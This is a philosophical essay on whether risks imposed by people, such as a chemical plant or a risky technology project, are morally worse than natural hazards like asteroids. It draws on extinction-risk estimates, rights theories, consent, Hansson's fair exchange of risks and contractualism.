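# The moral difference between natural hazards and risks imposed by people

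## Natural hazards, imposed risks and the features that separate them

An asteroid or a newly emerged virus is a *natural hazard*, a source of possible harm that no person's act created. A factory that leaks chemicals into a river produces an *imposed risk*, a chance of harm that one party's act creates for others who have not agreed to it. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists disagree about whether this difference matters morally in itself or whether only the probability and size of the harm should count. The question applies on the largest scale to *extinction risk*, the probability that every human being dies, leaving no descendants, because both nature and human projects can contribute to it.

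Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone, and a company begins a project, perhaps a very capable AI system, that has the same chance of killing everyone. If all that matters is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, the two risks are equally bad, and money is equally well spent on removing either. But we can reasonably ask the company what entitles it to continue, while it makes no sense to resent an asteroid. The two cases differ in more than one way, and whether that question points to a real moral difference depends on exactly what those differences are.

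### What usually differs

The risk from the company's project has a human cause, unlike the risk from the asteroid. Philosophers discuss this under the heading of *doing and allowing*, the distinction between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. A government that never looks for asteroids might allow a catastrophe, while the company would cause one. People can also cause a risk without choosing to, as when a traveller carries a new virus onto a plane before feeling ill. The company's directors did choose to put others at risk, and they could have chosen otherwise.

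Then there is consent, which the company never obtained from the people it endangers. Nobody agreed to the asteroid either, but in that case nobody was in a position to ask. The benefits differ too. The company's owners and customers may gain from the project while everyone shares the danger, whereas an asteroid pays no one. (Human projects vary a good deal here: a vaccination programme may spread its benefits as widely as its risks.)

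Last, people can hold a company to account. At one extreme, a defendant can plead an *act of God*, a legal defence that the harm came from a natural event no reasonable care could have guarded against. At the other, *strict liability* requires those who cause harm to pay for it even if they took all reasonable care. Extinction would leave no courts or claimants to apply either rule, so any accountability for it has to come beforehand.

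The origin of Covid-19 is disputed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, an update to his book on existential risk, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that credible investigations split about evenly on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, and that one laboratory's actions may therefore have killed more than 25 million people. He would have expected the trial of the century but saw mostly indifference. Though this is one observer's impression, it counts against assuming that a suspected human cause always makes people angrier.

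### A grid of four cases

A *voluntary risk* is a risk that a person chooses to take and could reasonably have avoided. Risks can be voluntary or involuntary, and they can come from nature or from people. There are everyday examples of all four combinations.

| | Voluntary | Involuntary |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | Buying a house on a fault line when safer houses cost about the same | Living on a planet that an asteroid may hit |
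| **Human-made** | Smoking cigarettes | Breathing a neighbour's cigarette smoke |

Both risks in the bottom row come from the same substance, cigarette smoke. A smoker who complains about the neighbour's smoke cannot be objecting to its human origin alone, because the smoker's own cigarettes are just as human-made. The asteroid and the company are both in the right-hand column. Nobody chose either risk, and nobody can move away from either. So even good evidence that people accept chosen risks more readily than unchosen ones does not bear directly on the comparison between the asteroid and the company. It has to be combined with evidence about cause, benefit or accountability.

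Real cases can also fall between these categories. A family that lives on a fault line because it can't afford to live elsewhere has not taken that risk voluntarily in the sense just given. If the builder of its home ignored the earthquake code, part of the family's danger from this natural hazard is human-made.

### Choosing a risk and agreeing to it

A risk can be voluntary or consented to without being both. Whether it is voluntary depends on the options of the person who bears it. *Consent* is that person's agreement, and where someone else creates the risk, it gives that other person a permission they did not have before. The buyer of the house on the fault line takes a voluntary risk without consenting to it, because there is nobody to give permission to. Someone who moves in beside a noisy, dirty factory for the low rent has chosen the exposure, but may still deny having told the owner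 that the pollution was acceptable.

People just as often agree to a risk when they have no reasonable alternative. For example, a patient with a failing heart signs the consent form for an operation that kills one patient in ten. The patient has no reasonable way to avoid a risk of death, because refusing means dying anyway, but the surgeon still needs the patient's consent and has it.

These are cases of *actual* consent, in which the person agreed. *Hypothetical* consent is only an argument that the person would agree if asked, and whether it can make an act permissible is a question for theories of rights. A company whose project endangers everyone is unlikely to have everyone's actual consent, though it may claim their hypothetical consent.

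### Luhmann's risk and danger

In *Risk*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann defined risk as the possibility that a decision, attributable to a decision maker, will have unexpected and harmful consequences, and danger as possible harm that people attribute to their surroundings. Those surroundings include other people, so his distinction resembles the one between human-made and natural hazards but is not the same. Satoshi Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* applies the distinction to the dispute over who or what caused the 2011 accident, and lists God, demons, nature and other individuals among the outside sources of danger.

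The same project is therefore a risk to those who decide on it and a danger to everybody else. To a bystander, the asteroid and the company are both dangers, but with the company, somebody sees the danger as a risk and thinks it worth taking.

The reference work *Unlocking Luhmann* illustrates the two positions with a smoker who accepts the high risk of cigarettes but objects to polluted air, even while knowing that smoking may do more damage. It also claims that no rational argument can convince the people affected that a risk is negligible, and gives the neighbours of a planned power plant as an example. The entry offers no data for this claim, which is surely too strong, since some towns welcome power plants. It is more believable that the neighbours may be objecting to something other than the calculated risk, so better calculations will not always persuade them.

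Luhmann's scheme also helps with hazards that change category. In the entry's example, rain was simply a danger until people invented the umbrella, after which a soaking became the result of deciding to leave the umbrella at home. Something similar happens to asteroids once people can track and perhaps deflect them. Stefan Kaufmann, writing on the sociology of security, cites Ewald's observation that people now attribute disasters to human responsibility rather than to God and providence. Both remarks describe where people place responsibility, without showing that they place it correctly.

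### How large the natural background is

*Background risk* is the chance of harm that people face whether or not anyone performs the act in question. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that humans are still here to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural hazards. This evidence covers all natural hazards, known or unknown, whereas adding up the probabilities for asteroids, volcanoes and so on could omit some.

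Suppose that the chance of natural extinction stays constant over time, at a rate μ per year. The probability that the species lasts at least t years is then

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt),

where T is the species' total lifespan. High rates make a long record of survival very improbable. At one chance in 100 per century, for instance, the odds of getting through 2,000 centuries are about two in a billion. The authors ran this backwards. With t at 200,000 years, they asked how high μ would have to be before survival to date became a one-in-a-million event, and the answer is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 1 in 14,000 per year. A looser test, which rules out rates only when they would make survival less likely than one in ten, gives a tighter bound of 1 in 87,000. Longer records push both figures down.

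| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly bound, one-in-a-million test | Yearly bound, one-in-ten test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

These are ceilings. The true rate could be far below any of them, and the record would look the same.

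Only a species that has survived can study its own survival, so the record might look reassuring however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this survivorship bias by adding a step that humans must pass before they can examine their own past, such as developing language, writing or science, and varying how long it takes. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias has little effect on the bounds. Even when they made the step extremely slow, the one-in-a-million bound rose by a factor of only about 1.2, and the one-in-ten bound by less than 2. The effect is small because the few lineages that become observers in a very dangerous world do so quickly, so they would look back on a much shorter history than ours.

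The argument fails if the step needs a fixed time and cannot come early. If that time is τ, the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), and when τ is close to 200,000 years the record provides almost no information about μ. The authors think this implausible. At a rate of one extinction per 10,000 years, they put the chance of surviving for 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million (the formula gives nearer 1 in 500 million), and they see no reason to be confident that a scientist appearing early would be even less likely. They point out that art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

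The bound was also checked against evidence that survivorship bias affects less. High estimates for mammals are about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below the upper bounds based on 200,000 years of human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Supervolcanoes are a harder case because one recent estimate puts eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, close to the loosest bound. But people in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, so eruptions of that size evidently do not always cause human extinction.

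More seriously, the bound covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites Seth Baum's caution that the calculation leaves out how old hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Pandemics are the clearest example, because a new virus may have a natural origin but air travel spreads it. Both ÓhÉigeartaigh and Ord, in his interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, therefore decline to group pandemics with asteroids. Even so, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that anyone who gives a natural disease more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

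### Ord's comparison with human-made risk

No such record exists for nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so estimates of their risk rely on judgement. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (80,000 Hours, 2020), Ord gave 1 in 6 as his best guess for the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or another outcome such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The figure assumes that people respond to the threats; if they mostly ignored them, he would say 1 in 3. *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (AlterNet, 2020) reports his figure for all natural causes together as 1 in 10,000. Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of that. A ten-kilometre asteroid has about one chance in 1.5 million of striking in an average century, and Ord told 80,000 Hours that the chance for the coming century is at most a hundredth of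 that, because astronomers have tracked the large ones.

By these totals, the century's overall risk is some 1,700 times the natural part. The two figures are not equally reliable. The natural one sits just under the tightest bound in the table, about 1 in 8,700 per century, though Ord co-authored that bound, so the agreement is not an independent check. The human-made one rests on his reading of technologies with little or no history. Ord cautions, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that his estimates should show the right order of magnitude and no more. Five years before making these estimates, Ord (2015), in *Will we cause our own extinction?*, claimed only that human causes produce "ten or more times" the natural risk.

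We can be more confident that human-made extinction risk exceeds natural risk than about the size of the gap. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most conservative upper bound on annual natural risk. This calculation depends on Kennedy's guess and the assumed one in a thousand. Ord told 80,000 Hours that humanity's survival record gives no reassurance that human-made risks are low, though it doesn't show that they are high.

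The *dominant-risk argument* claims that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks people already face. Even on Ord's low estimate of natural risk, a project with a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending humanity this century would count as acceptable. The fossil record doesn't support the step from "smaller" to "acceptable", which needs a moral premise.

### From attitudes to justification

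Fossils can bound the size of a risk, and researchers can make an informed guess where there are no fossils, but neither method can establish whether two risks of the same size are equally objectionable. To study that question, many researchers have turned to what people do and think. Economists infer what people value, or their *revealed preferences*, from choices such as which jobs people accept at what wage. These choices show what people put up with, given their options and what they know. Surveys record what people say they would accept, and controlled experiments can hold the harm fixed while changing only its cause, which rarely happens in everyday life. Experimenters look for patterns such as *betrayal aversion*, the tendency to demand better odds when another person, rather than chance, decides the outcome. Legal rules show what courts and legislatures have settled on, partly for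 moral reasons and partly because some rules are cheaper to administer. Case histories show which hazards people managed to prevent, and what they knew when they took a risk.

Suppose the evidence all agreed, and people everywhere would tolerate the company's risk only if it were a hundred times smaller than the asteroid's. They might be responding to a wrong that the company does them. They might just as well distrust the company's figures, in which case they do not regard the two risks as equal. Or they might be angrier at agents than at rocks for no reason they would endorse on reflection. The smoker who objects to polluted air fits all three explanations. Data on how strongly people object therefore cannot show by itself that they have stronger grounds to object. That also requires a philosophical argument that their objections respond to something that matters morally.

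Moral philosophers disagree about whether to judge a risk *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex post*, by what happens to the people it harms. On a *person-affecting view*, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. The generations that extinction would prevent therefore add nothing to its badness, whether an asteroid or a company causes it. Philosophers do test such views against common convictions, and a conviction that survives careful questioning is some evidence for the principle behind it. Governments also have reason to know which risks people will refuse, whether or not the refusal is justified. But inferring what is right from public attitudes is no safer when those attitudes are lenient. Even if the public were indifferent to the possibility that a laboratory started a pandemic, that would not show that the laboratory owed the dead nothing.

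## The case from rights and consent

In one argument from theories of rights, an asteroid wrongs nobody, however many people it kills, because it has no duties. But if a company has a duty not to expose people to danger without their agreement, it wrongs everyone it exposes in this way as soon as its project starts, even if none of them is ever harmed. The argument has to establish two claims that philosophers dispute: that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it, and that exposing people to a mere chance of harm can wrong them.

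### A plant and a seep

Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of a million neighbours to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Gas seeping naturally from the hillside behind the plant exposes the same people to an additional risk of the same size. A passer-by who understands the danger could seal the seep in an afternoon.

On average, the plant and the seep each kill one person. If each neighbour's fate is independent of the others', the chance that the plant kills at least one of them is

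1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The risks could also be linked, as they are with extinction, so that the plant almost certainly kills nobody but has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding and killing all its neighbours. The average number of deaths is still one, and each neighbour's chance of dying hasn't changed. A theory based only on the risk to each individual therefore gives the same verdict on a plant that will probably kill someone and one that will probably kill nobody but might kill everyone.

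### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by where the threat comes from. Woollard (2008) explains in *Doing and allowing, threats and sequences* that, on the best version of Foot's account, an agent brings about a harm only if their behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. Production at the plant is part of the sequence that leads to a neighbour's death. The seep was leaking long before the passer-by arrived, so a passer-by who walks on merely allows any harm that follows.

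Woollard thinks this account escapes the main objections but is incomplete, because it doesn't settle which conditions belong to the sequence. Suppose the seep already had a cap and a scrap dealer took it. He didn't create the gas, yet few of us would say he only allowed it to escape. According to the survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Warren Quinn instead drew the line between action and inaction, which seems to put the scrap dealer in the same category as the plant's owner. People can evidently impose a risk just by removing what held back a natural hazard.

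Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm as a matter of rights. James Rachels had challenged the distinction by comparing a man who drowns a child in the bath for an inheritance with a man who comes to do the same, finds the child already drowning, and watches. The second man seems just as bad as the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Quinn replied to cases like this that the distinction mainly concerns what it takes to justify an act. Neither man has any justification, so comparing them can't show whether killing needs a stronger justification than letting someone die.

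Woollard's *If This Is My Body* defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm by starting from ownership. Something belongs to a person only if she has special authority over it, and she would have no such authority over her body if others could damage it whenever it suited their needs. A review of her later book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes causal from normative imposition. The plant imposes causally on a neighbour when its chemicals enter his lungs. A requirement to prevent every harm within reach would impose normatively on the passer-by, because it would put his time and body at the disposal of anyone in need. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore protects both the neighbours from the owner and the passer-by from the neighbours.

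This defence works better for individuals than for institutions. A government that refuses to pay for telescopes to detect asteroids can't appeal to a right over its own body. People killed by an asteroid may have a serious complaint against officials who could have detected it in advance.

### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

Foot, Quinn and Woollard discuss harm, but there is a fair chance that the plant will never harm anyone. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, adapts a familiar case to separate risk from harm. A plays Russian roulette on B, who is asleep. The chamber is empty, and B never finds out. Still, no amount of pleasure could justify what A did. A third party could have used force to stop it, and the state could punish A for it. Smith treats these as signs, though not proof, that A infringed one of B's rights. Since B came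 to no harm, it would have to be a right against risk.

The obvious objection is that A took nothing from B, who slept well and woke up healthy. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, thinks that nobody has yet given more than a sketch of how a merely possible harm could infringe a right. "Imposing Risks" (1985), an essay by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, offers the objection some support. Thomson imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She held that it was permissible to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. So what a person ought not to do can depend on how things turn out, whatever the evidence suggested beforehand. She was also reluctant to dismiss the general view that only actual consequences count. On that view, if the plant happens to kill nobody, its owner has been lucky and the neighbours have no complaint.

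One reply is that moral rules have to guide people before they know the results. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) describes an engineer who lets a very heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, so if only results mattered, the engineer would have done the right thing. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek makes a similar criticism of Thomson in his book on imposing risk (reviewed in the online law journal Jotwell). He measures risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would have gathered. This standard allows for honest ignorance but doesn't excuse an owner who avoided finding out what the chimney emits.

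Oberdiek also tries to say what the unharmed person loses. He argues that imposing a risk interferes with autonomy because it closes off options that were safe before. If someone lays traps on half the paths in a wood, a walker who happens to take a clear path is unhurt but has fewer safe ways to go. It is harder to say which option the sleeping B lost. The seep also closes off just as many safe options as the plant does, so lost options can't distinguish the two unless it also matters that a person closed them off.

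In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) argues that bearing a risk makes a person worse off in prospect. He measures this burden by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a one-unit harm that is certain to happen. His measure also does not distinguish imposed risks from natural ones, since the plant and the seep burden each neighbour equally.

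Neither reply identifies a loss unique to risks imposed by people. The sleeper's complaint seems to be about how A treated him. A was ready to see him die for a trivial reward, and that is true even if the chamber was empty. Hansson makes the general point that risks do not simply exist; people take them, run them or impose them on others.

### What the owner and the passer-by must do

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considered three rules for acts that might violate someone's rights. Society could prohibit the act and punish those who do it, permit it if the agent compensates anyone who is actually harmed, or permit it if the agent pays everyone who bears the risk. All three rules require an agent who can be forbidden to act or made to pay, and a natural hazard such as the seep has no such agent.

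The table applies these ideas to the plant and the seep, which are not examples their authors used.

| What matters | The plant's owner | The passer-by at the seep |
|---|---|---|
| Doing and allowing | Needs a strong justification for any harm the plant does | Needs a weaker one for walking on, though a trivial excuse may not be enough |
| Actual results | Breaks the duty not to kill only if somebody dies | Kills nobody, whatever happens |
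| Nozick's three rules | Must stop, or compensate the victims, or pay all million neighbours | Owes no help that anyone may enforce |
| Burdens and benefits | Must have the neighbours' consent or a benefit that sufficiently outweighs their burdens | Infringes no right against risk |
| Lost safe options | Must investigate the danger and justify closing off options, even if nobody dies | Closes off no options |

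A right against risk gives the neighbours a claim on the plant's owner but none on the passer-by. If the passer-by ought to seal the seep, it is because he has a separate duty to help, which the law treats differently. The neighbours might well prefer a claim on him instead, because sealing the seep would save as many lives as closing the plant, perhaps at lower cost.

The owner can't defend the plant by citing the natural danger from the hillside either. In Smith's example, a neighbour who makes toast imposes only the risk that the toast will cause a fire, not the background risk of fire. Similarly, the owner is responsible for the risk the plant adds. On the dominant-risk argument, people may impose risk up to the level of the natural danger, but nothing in a theory of rights gives them that permission.

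### The paralysis problem

The owner has a better answer, which is that the neighbours impose risks too. Some of them put pedestrians at risk by driving to the meeting where they denounced the plant. Others heat their houses with coal and send the smoke over everybody else. Even making a slice of toast carries some chance of starting a fire that kills the people next door, which Smith puts at around one in billions. If everyone has a strict right not to bear any risk from others, all of this is forbidden, and so is nearly everything else people do.

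Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Anyone who objects to the plant on grounds of rights has to explain why driving to the meeting was acceptable.

### Thresholds

If people have a right only against high risks, some acts that seem monstrous could be permissible. With the threshold at one in 500,000, a figure Smith uses for illustration, the toast and the plant are both permissible. But suppose A picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and fires it at B, who is asleep. The chance of death is one in 600,000, so A's act also falls below the threshold.

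Nozick's more basic worry was that the natural rights tradition sets no minimum size for a harm, so it is hard to see why there should be a minimum probability of harm. In that tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights.

Thresholds also let people make a danger permissible by spreading it over more people. In McCarthy's example, a man can dump a poisonous chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or in a river, which gives a million people a one-in-a-million chance each. A threshold set between those probabilities forbids using the pond and allows using the river, although using the river would cause 100,000 times as many deaths on average. The same rule would treat a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, which would kill eight billion people, no more severely than a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person.

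Smith tries to defend thresholds by measuring how abnormal a harm would be rather than how probable it is. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation, and proposes that we have a right against being put at risk of harm unless that harm would be abnormal enough. If making toast kills a neighbour, people will ask about faulty wiring, or what was next to the toaster, or why nobody put the fire out. Because the death needs this kind of explanation, making toast does not infringe the neighbour's right. The roulette does infringe B's right, however many revolvers A chooses from, because the bullet had to be somewhere and B's death would need no special explanation.

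This works well for the revolver cases, and it also means that nobody can avoid infringing rights by spreading a danger across more people. If it would be normal for somebody in a group to die, there must be a particular member whose death would be normal. Whether the plant's owner infringes any rights now depends on how a death would come about. Suppose the dose that neighbours breathe in varies from day to day, and the highest doses kill. A death then needs no special explanation, and the owner infringes a million rights. But if a neighbour can die only when several safety valves fail together, the owner may infringe none, even though the probabilities are the same. Smith accepts a similar result for a poisoned river behind a high fence, even if somebody downstream will probably climb over and be poisoned. He suggests that those who disagree should stop trying to derive the answer from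 individual rights alone.

Smith's proposal is least convincing for very large disasters. Its threshold does not become stricter as the number of possible deaths rises, and the builders of almost any dangerous machine can say that a catastrophe would need a special explanation because they fitted safeguards against it. If the technology is unfamiliar, nobody may know what its normal operation looks like.

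### Trading burdens against benefits

McCarthy sets no threshold. He accepts that even the tiniest imposed risk infringes a right, but denies that rights are absolute. If you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of your medicine to stay alive, I may take it, though I'll owe you for it. In general, the greater the burden on the right-holder, the greater the benefit needed to justify the infringement. Ordinary driving easily meets this standard. Speeding meets it if there is a critically injured passenger in the car, but exposing somebody to high levels of radiation normally doesn't, whatever the benefit.

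The plant's owner would have to weigh its products against a small burden on each of a million people. McCarthy thinks that their rights add up to a stronger constraint than one person's would, though he admits that nobody has a complete theory of how rights add up. He also thinks that people who impose risks should ask for consent first, unless asking would be unduly onerous. Asking is more onerous when more people are at risk, so the duty to ask is weakest where an act endangers everyone, which is an awkward consequence for his view.

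Smith doubts that a right can be worth much if a wish for toast outweighs it. Also, a Sunday drive and a game of Russian roulette with a million chambers might carry the same risk and give the same pleasure, so weighing burdens and benefits wouldn't explain why the roulette seems worse. McCarthy suggests that the player intends to impose the risk, while the driver merely foresees it. Smith answers with a man whose toaster is broken and who plays roulette on B because someone has promised him a slice of toast. The man doesn't care whether B is at risk, but this is hardly better than intending the risk, so intentions don't explain the difference either.

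The kind of benefit at stake may matter. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, finds it especially objectionable to risk great harm to someone, without consent, for another person's *pure benefit*, meaning a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. It seems right to drive a little less carefully than usual to save a stranger from chronic pain, but indefensible to do so to heighten somebody's pleasure, even if the pleasure is very great. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, but the contrast is plausible without that view. The risk from a plant that makes antibiotics would be easier to justify than the risk from a plant that makes perfume.

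### Compensation

If the owner pays for the damage, the neighbours may have nothing left to complain about. It is less clear whether people who were put at risk but not harmed should also be paid. A driver who hits nobody doesn't normally owe the pedestrians anything. If he had to pay every one of them for the risk, few people could afford to drive, and the paralysis would return.

Paying only the victims avoids this, if someone can identify them. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5% among 1,000 people. About 15 of them fall ill, and about ten of those would have done so anyway, but no one can tell which ten. The plant's neighbours might have the same problem, because if the chemicals and the gas cause the same illness, a widow can't show which of them killed her husband. Even if she could, the payment could go only to those he left behind, not to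 him.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

Consent would settle the matter more clearly. If all million neighbours agree to the risk, the owner may go ahead with the plant. But a single refusal would stop it, and the same rule would let any resident ban all cars from town. Hansson concludes that people with such vetoes would block one another. Actual consent works for medical experiments because researchers can leave out anyone who declines, but the plant's owner cannot keep the air pollution away from one household that refuses.

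*Tacit* consent is agreement inferred from conduct, such as staying in a place or accepting its advantages. It avoids the veto because nobody has to agree explicitly. But conduct shows agreement only if the person could reasonably have done otherwise. David Hume made this objection in the 18th century to the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. He wrote that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep agrees to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Staying may show consent when neighbours can easily move, but those who can't afford to move are in no better position than Hume's passenger.

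That leaves *hypothetical* consent. In the best-known version, people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Whether they would accept a risk depends on how they are supposed to handle uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, the economist John Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone, so they would choose the rules with the best average result. They would allow the plant if its benefits were worth more than one life. John Rawls assumed they knew nothing about their chances and concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. If the worst position is that of the neighbour who dies, Rawls's reasoning seems to forbid the plant, and probably cars as well.

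Rawls proposed his rule for the basic structure of a society, so applying it to chimneys may be unfair to him. But the disagreement shows how little imagined consent contributes. Hansson points out that if the imagined parties agree only because they all follow the same rule for decisions under risk, that rule has settled the question. Other contractualists drop the imagined choice and ask what each person could reasonably reject, an approach that needs separate discussion.

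### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions and asks when we may override it. He considers a series of rules, revising each one that fails. If we may expose someone to a risk whenever the total benefit outweighs it, we can sacrifice her for strangers. Requiring that the benefit to her outweigh the risk would stop traffic, because she gains nothing from most of the cars that pass her.

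A person put at risk by other people's driving still gains from a practice in which everybody may drive. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Drivers exchange the same kind of risk, but the exchange can also be indirect. Someone who lives beside a factory and never uses its products may buy goods from a distant factory, whose neighbours use what is made beside her. Hansson's rule permits imposing a risk on someone if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

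A social system can work to everyone's advantage and still be unjust. For example, a society might have a sheltered upper class and a lower class that does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore adds that the system must be equitable, so that each person gets a fair share of what it produces.

This seems to me the best way out of paralysis. It explains why the neighbours may drive to their meeting, and it gives them two definite questions to ask there. They can ask what they get from the arrangement that includes the plant, and whether their share is fair. An owner who lives upwind and keeps the profits will struggle to answer. The rule also excludes roulette, since no sensible system of exchange includes it. Hansson calls the proposal preliminary, and much depends on what counts as "equitable", because there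 is no formula for comparing a share of cheap fertiliser with a one-in-a-million chance of death.

The risk from the seep is not part of any exchange, and the neighbours get nothing in return for bearing it. If they want protection, they can share the cost of sealing the seep, as people do with flood defences.

### When the harm is everyone's death

If the plant instead had a one-in-a-million chance of killing every human being, compensation and any other form of accountability would have to come beforehand, since no one would be left afterward. If ten dollars were a fair price for a one-in-a-million risk of death, the company would owe the world's eight billion people 80 billion dollars before it could start. This scheme is at least coherent, but it would force the risk on people who would have refused the money, and only the company would have chosen the deal.

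Tacit consent cannot justify a risk imposed on everyone on Earth, because no one can leave to avoid it, whereas even Hume's passenger could jump off the ship. Requiring actual consent would in practice prohibit the risk, since every adult would have to agree and there would have to be some way to decide for children. We can still ask what people would agree to, but the dispute over whether they would choose the best average result or protect whoever ends up worst off matters more here than anywhere else.

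Hansson's rule also faces two problems. First, reciprocity is plausible between drivers because they endanger one another to about the same degree, but very few people are in a position to endanger humanity, and the rest have nothing comparable to exchange. Second, systems of exchange depend on repetition. A person who loses by one risk can gain by many others, and the survivors can change the rules when the losses fall unfairly. Hansson notes that gains elsewhere cannot level out a nuclear war, however many decisions we group together. He makes this point against maximising average results, but it applies equally to a system of exchange that the catastrophe would end.

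The remaining justification is the demanding rule that Hansson set aside because it would stop road traffic. It requires a risk to bring a greater benefit to the very person who bears it. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. A space agency can push it away, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the push will cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The agency imposes an extinction risk on people who haven't agreed to it, but it also reduces each person's risk about a hundredfold. This justification doesn't depend on paying anyone afterwards or on anyone being free to leave, and it takes nothing from one person for the sake of another.

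Few projects are like that. The owners of a dangerous project usually expect to gain more than the people they endanger, and even when the benefits are widely shared, some people gain more than others. A treatment for a fatal disease might justify a small extra risk to someone who has the disease, but her healthy neighbour bears the same risk and may never need the treatment.

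## What can be justified to each person when everyone is at risk

The company owes a justification to the healthy neighbour, who may die for a treatment she never needs. According to *contractualism*, a theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), whether an act is right or wrong depends on whether it can be justified to each person. An act is wrong if any principle that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Roughly, a person can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens her more heavily than some alternative would burden anyone else.

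*Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015) explains that on Scanlon's version of contractualism, only individuals have complaints, and we compare those complaints in pairs, however many people share them. In a well-known example from Scanlon, electrical equipment has fallen on a man's arm at a television station during a World Cup match, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. No single viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as his pain, so the station must go off the air even if millions are watching.

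Contractualism can apply to natural hazards because people can reject the principles officials follow in dealing with them. Scanlon holds that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when we can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. If officials could push an asteroid aside with so little sacrifice but left it alone, they would be relying on a principle that everyone in its path could reject. The contractualist question is therefore whether anyone could have acted differently. The answer can be yes for a natural hazard and is always yes for the company's project. The strength of people's complaint against the company depends on how much a one-in-a-million chance of death counts.

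### How much a chance of death counts

On the *ex ante* view, a person's complaint is the loss she might suffer multiplied by her chance of suffering it. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends this view, and Aaron James has defended a similar one. On the *ex post* view, as Zameska puts it, we have to consider the full value of an outcome, whatever its probability. If one neighbour in a million is going to die, then on this view that neighbour has the same complaint as someone facing certain death.

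Fried reads Scanlon as taking the ex post side from the start. In 1982 Scanlon considered the kind of principle that Harsanyi's imagined choosers would agree on. Some people, whom he called the Losers, do extremely badly under it, while an alternative principle would leave nobody nearly so badly off. Scanlon thought the Losers could reasonably object, even though the gamble had been a good one for everybody beforehand.

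Fried argues that the ex ante view leads contractualists back to adding up gains and losses, which they wanted to avoid, while the ex post view brings back the paralysis problem. She uses the philosopher John Taurek's case of a rescuer who can save either five people on one rock or one person on another. Someone who doesn't yet know where she will be standing wants the rescuer to save the five, since she is five times as likely to be among them. Once she learns that she is the one alone, she will almost certainly want the rescuer to save her instead. Similarly, if people choose principles by their prospects, and the good and bad chances are spread evenly among them, each will favour roughly the principle with the best total result. But if each person can see her own fate in advance, few of us would agree to die so that other people could have a new bridge or avoid chicken pox.

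Scanlon answers that a principle demanding more than reasonable precautions would confine everyone's life too much. A ban on all driving or building would be a heavy burden, but it's hard to see how the burden on any one person could outweigh another person's death. Fried concludes that we can't regulate ordinary risky conduct without considering how many people are affected.

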